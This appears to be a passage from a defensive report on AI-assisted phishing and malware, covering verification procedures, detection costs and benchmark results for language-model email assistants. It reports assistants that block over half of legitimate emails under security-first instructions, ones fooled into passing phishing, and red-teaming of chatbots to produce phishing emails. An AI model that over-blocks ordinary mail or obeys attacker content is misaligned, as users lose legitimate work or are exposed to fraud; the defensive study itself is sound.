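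For payments, the usual rule is that employees must confirm a request another way, such as by phone, before changing a supplier's bank details or sending an unusual sum. The employee has to make the call, using a number from the company's records, because the number in the email may be the criminal's. An incoming call may also be from the criminal, since chatbots can write phone scripts too. The check doesn't depend on anything in the email, so the quality of the email no longer matters. When Heiding and colleagues prompted language models for advice on answering suspicious emails, the output also included checking through a second channel.

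### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 employees each receive a phishing email that leads to a fake login page. With a generic email, 4% click, and half of those enter their password. The attacker then switches to personalised emails, and the click rate triples to 12%. Tripling is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, since BIFOLD reports a 2.4-fold increase and the fairest comparison in the Braunschweig data gave a 1.8-fold increase.

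If $N$ people receive the email, $c$ is the click rate, $s$ is the share of clickers who enter a password and $e$ is the share of stolen logins that a control makes useless, the expected number of usable logins is

$$N \times c \times s \times (1 - e)$$

The table compares a control that stops criminals from using 95% of stolen logins with training that cuts clicks by an eighth, roughly the relative difference in San Diego. (The other numbers are invented.)

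| | Generic email | Personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 40 | 120 |
| People who enter a password | 20 | 60 |
| Usable logins with training only | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Usable logins with the login control only | 1 | 3 |

With the login control, the attacker gets three usable logins from the better email, compared with the 20 the worse email would have produced without the control. Training falls far short of offsetting the tripled click rate.

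But an attacker may need only one account. If each of the 60 stolen logins independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. So a control that stops 95% of stolen logins reduces the damage a lot but doesn't keep a persistent attacker out. The control would have to stop 99.9% of stolen logins to bring the chance of a break-in down to about 6%.

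The 5% probably have something in common. They may be 50 people who still use an old system that accepts passwords alone. The team can find those accounts and fix them, or at least limit what they can reach.

### Reducing what attackers can look up

BIFOLD's summary also recommends making it harder to link public information to a person. In the Braunschweig experiment, searches for nearly half of the employees' addresses found nothing usable, so the program could send those employees only generic emails. If a university replaced the addresses on its web pages with contact forms, such a program would find less information.

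A more determined attacker could search for names instead and guess the email addresses, which often follow a pattern. In Heiding's trial, the AI started with people's names, affiliations and fields of work and built an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile for 88% of them. Many people also need to be easy to find, such as academics, sales staff and job seekers. Heiding and colleagues therefore suggest first removing information that helps an attacker but doesn't benefit the person, such as an old conference page that lists a private phone number.

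None of these studies tested whether removing public information reduces clicks, so the benefit is uncertain. The amount of public information about employees is also a poor guide to who needs help most, since the Braunschweig employees with the longest profiles clicked least often.

### Language models as phishing detectors

Security teams can also use language models to check incoming email. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97.25%, and didn't flag any of the 18 legitimate ones. Screening 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

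Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18. If 1,000 employees each receive 40 emails a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 400 emails a day.

All ten emails that Claude missed were ordinary phishing emails from public collections and one researcher's inbox. Claude caught all 301 AI-written emails, but the researchers' own tool had produced them from the same instructions. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, so if the tool's addresses had something in common, these emails may have been easier to catch than a real attacker's.

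GPT-4o's results depended heavily on which model had written the email:

| Source of the phishing email | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 100% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 22% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Public collections and an inbox | 69% | 81% |

(The AI-written rows cover 50 emails each, all addressed to invented people.)

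A company that had tested GPT-4o only on old phishing emails would have expected it to catch about two-thirds of attacks, but it caught almost none of the emails written by Claude. Lowering the threshold for suspicion wouldn't have helped much, because GPT-4o gave Claude's phishing emails an average suspicion score of 24 out of 100 and the legitimate emails an average of 22.

The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier test with 20 emails, models did better when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what its purpose was. Heiding and colleagues conclude that asking about suspicion doesn't increase false alarms, but they also report that Mistral's model produced many.

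Litvak tested the effect of instructions much more thoroughly. He had 11 models act as email assistants that decide on their own whether to follow or block the links in an email. Each model judged 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under ten sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 decisions. A language model wrote the phishing emails around real malicious links.

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one set of instructions and 97% under another. The averages across all 11 models also varied a great deal:

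| Main instruction to the assistant | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

An assistant is useless if it blocks more than half of legitimate emails and dangerous if it lets through more than half of phishing emails. The efficiency instruction tells the model to act as an executive assistant whose main concern is avoiding delays, which is a natural way to set up a product meant to save people time.

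Litvak got much better results by telling the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in his test, and people in real offices often send links to shared documents or video calls hosted by other companies. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 extra legitimate emails in which the domains differed.

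Attackers can also satisfy the rule easily by registering one domain and using it for both the sender and the link. Litvak's set included 73 such emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of them. In nearly all of the longer answers that let such an email through, the models' reasoning relied on the matching domains. The models followed the instruction correctly, but it wrongly assumed that attackers would not use matching domains.

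Some strong models did worse with the narrower rule. Claude Haiku 4.5's catch rate fell from 94.6% to 75.4%, which Litvak attributes to the model no longer using other helpful clues. Before the change, however, Haiku was also blocking 81% of legitimate emails, so much of its earlier success came from blocking most emails.

Before using an email assistant, a team should therefore test the exact model and instructions together on a sample of its own legitimate mail, and repeat the test whenever either changes. Litvak also recommends giving the model outside information, such as how recently a domain was registered. An attacker can freely choose a new domain's name but can't easily make the domain look old.

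The classifier from Mishra and colleagues screens requests to a language model, not incoming email. It would suit a company that runs an open-weight model for its staff and wants to stop employees, or intruders using their accounts, from writing phishing messages with it.

### Red-team output as training data

A red team that gets chatbots to write 500 phishing emails has also produced 500 labelled examples for training an email filter. Fresh examples are useful because public collections can be old. Some of the ordinary phishing emails in Heiding's test, for example, came from a collection made in 2007.

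Suppose a filter is trained on phishing emails from a red-team test of one chatbot and on legitimate emails written by people. It could score very well just by recognising the chatbot's style. In use, it would then flag a customer's genuine complaint that the same chatbot had polished, and miss a scam written by a different model or by a person. Heiding and colleagues cite a style-based detector that was 96% accurate, but such detectors become less useful as more people write legitimate emails with AI.

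To reduce this risk, the team can have the same models write both the phishing and the legitimate examples, and include phishing written by people. It should then leave one model's emails out of the training data and test the filter on them. If the filter catches 98% of emails from the models it trained on and 60% from the one it didn't, the lower figure better indicates how it will handle the next new model. In their review of AI-written phishing, Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors, five from academia and five from industry. They also concluded that researchers need to evaluate defences across different models and ways of manipulating those models.

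GuardPhish's classifier may have learned to tell two chatbots' styles apart. The phone-call channel offers a simple check, because Grok wrote both the phishing and the legitimate requests there. If the classifier is as accurate on phone calls as on emails, it probably isn't relying on the difference in style. But Mishra and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for all four channels together.

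### Detecting AI-assisted malware

Some of the signatures that antivirus software looks for are easier to evade than others. The simplest is a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character gives the file a completely different hash. Other signatures match a distinctive stretch of code, so criminals have to rewrite more of the program to avoid them, but a language model can do that easily. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which language models also produced constantly changing code for phishing pages, and tools that examined only the code failed to detect it.

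A program's behavior is harder to change than its code, because it follows from the program's purpose. A password stealer has to open the browser's store of saved passwords and send the contents somewhere, no matter who wrote it or how. Ransomware has to overwrite many files. A single rule that raises an alarm when an unfamiliar program reads the password store can therefore catch many password stealers, including new ones.

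Detection by behaviour has its own weaknesses. A backup program also rewrites a lot of files, so the tool has to be set up to allow the programs that are supposed to do this. The malware also has to start running before the tool can detect it, and by then some of the passwords may have been stolen. Attackers can try to switch the tool off first, or test their program against it until the tool no longer detects it, as the Russian espionage group did. Matching known files is still worthwhile because it is fast and stops the many criminals who reuse old malware unchanged, leaving behavioural rules to deal with the malware it misses.

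Analysts who examine a malware sample sometimes look for signs that a language model helped write it, such as comments explaining every step, unusually tidy names, placeholder values that nobody filled in, and calls to functions that don't exist. None of these signs is conclusive, because a criminal may have copied the code from a tutorial, and removing the comments takes seconds. The signs also don't help analysts decide whether a program is malicious, because much ordinary software now contains AI-written code.

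Knowing that a model was involved rarely changes how a team blocks the malware, but it can help an investigation. Two samples with the same odd placeholder may come from the same person. Malware that contacts a commercial language model while it runs may contain the attacker's instructions to the model and an API key. Analysts can search other samples for the same key and report it to the AI developer, which can shut down the account and check what else its owner asked for.
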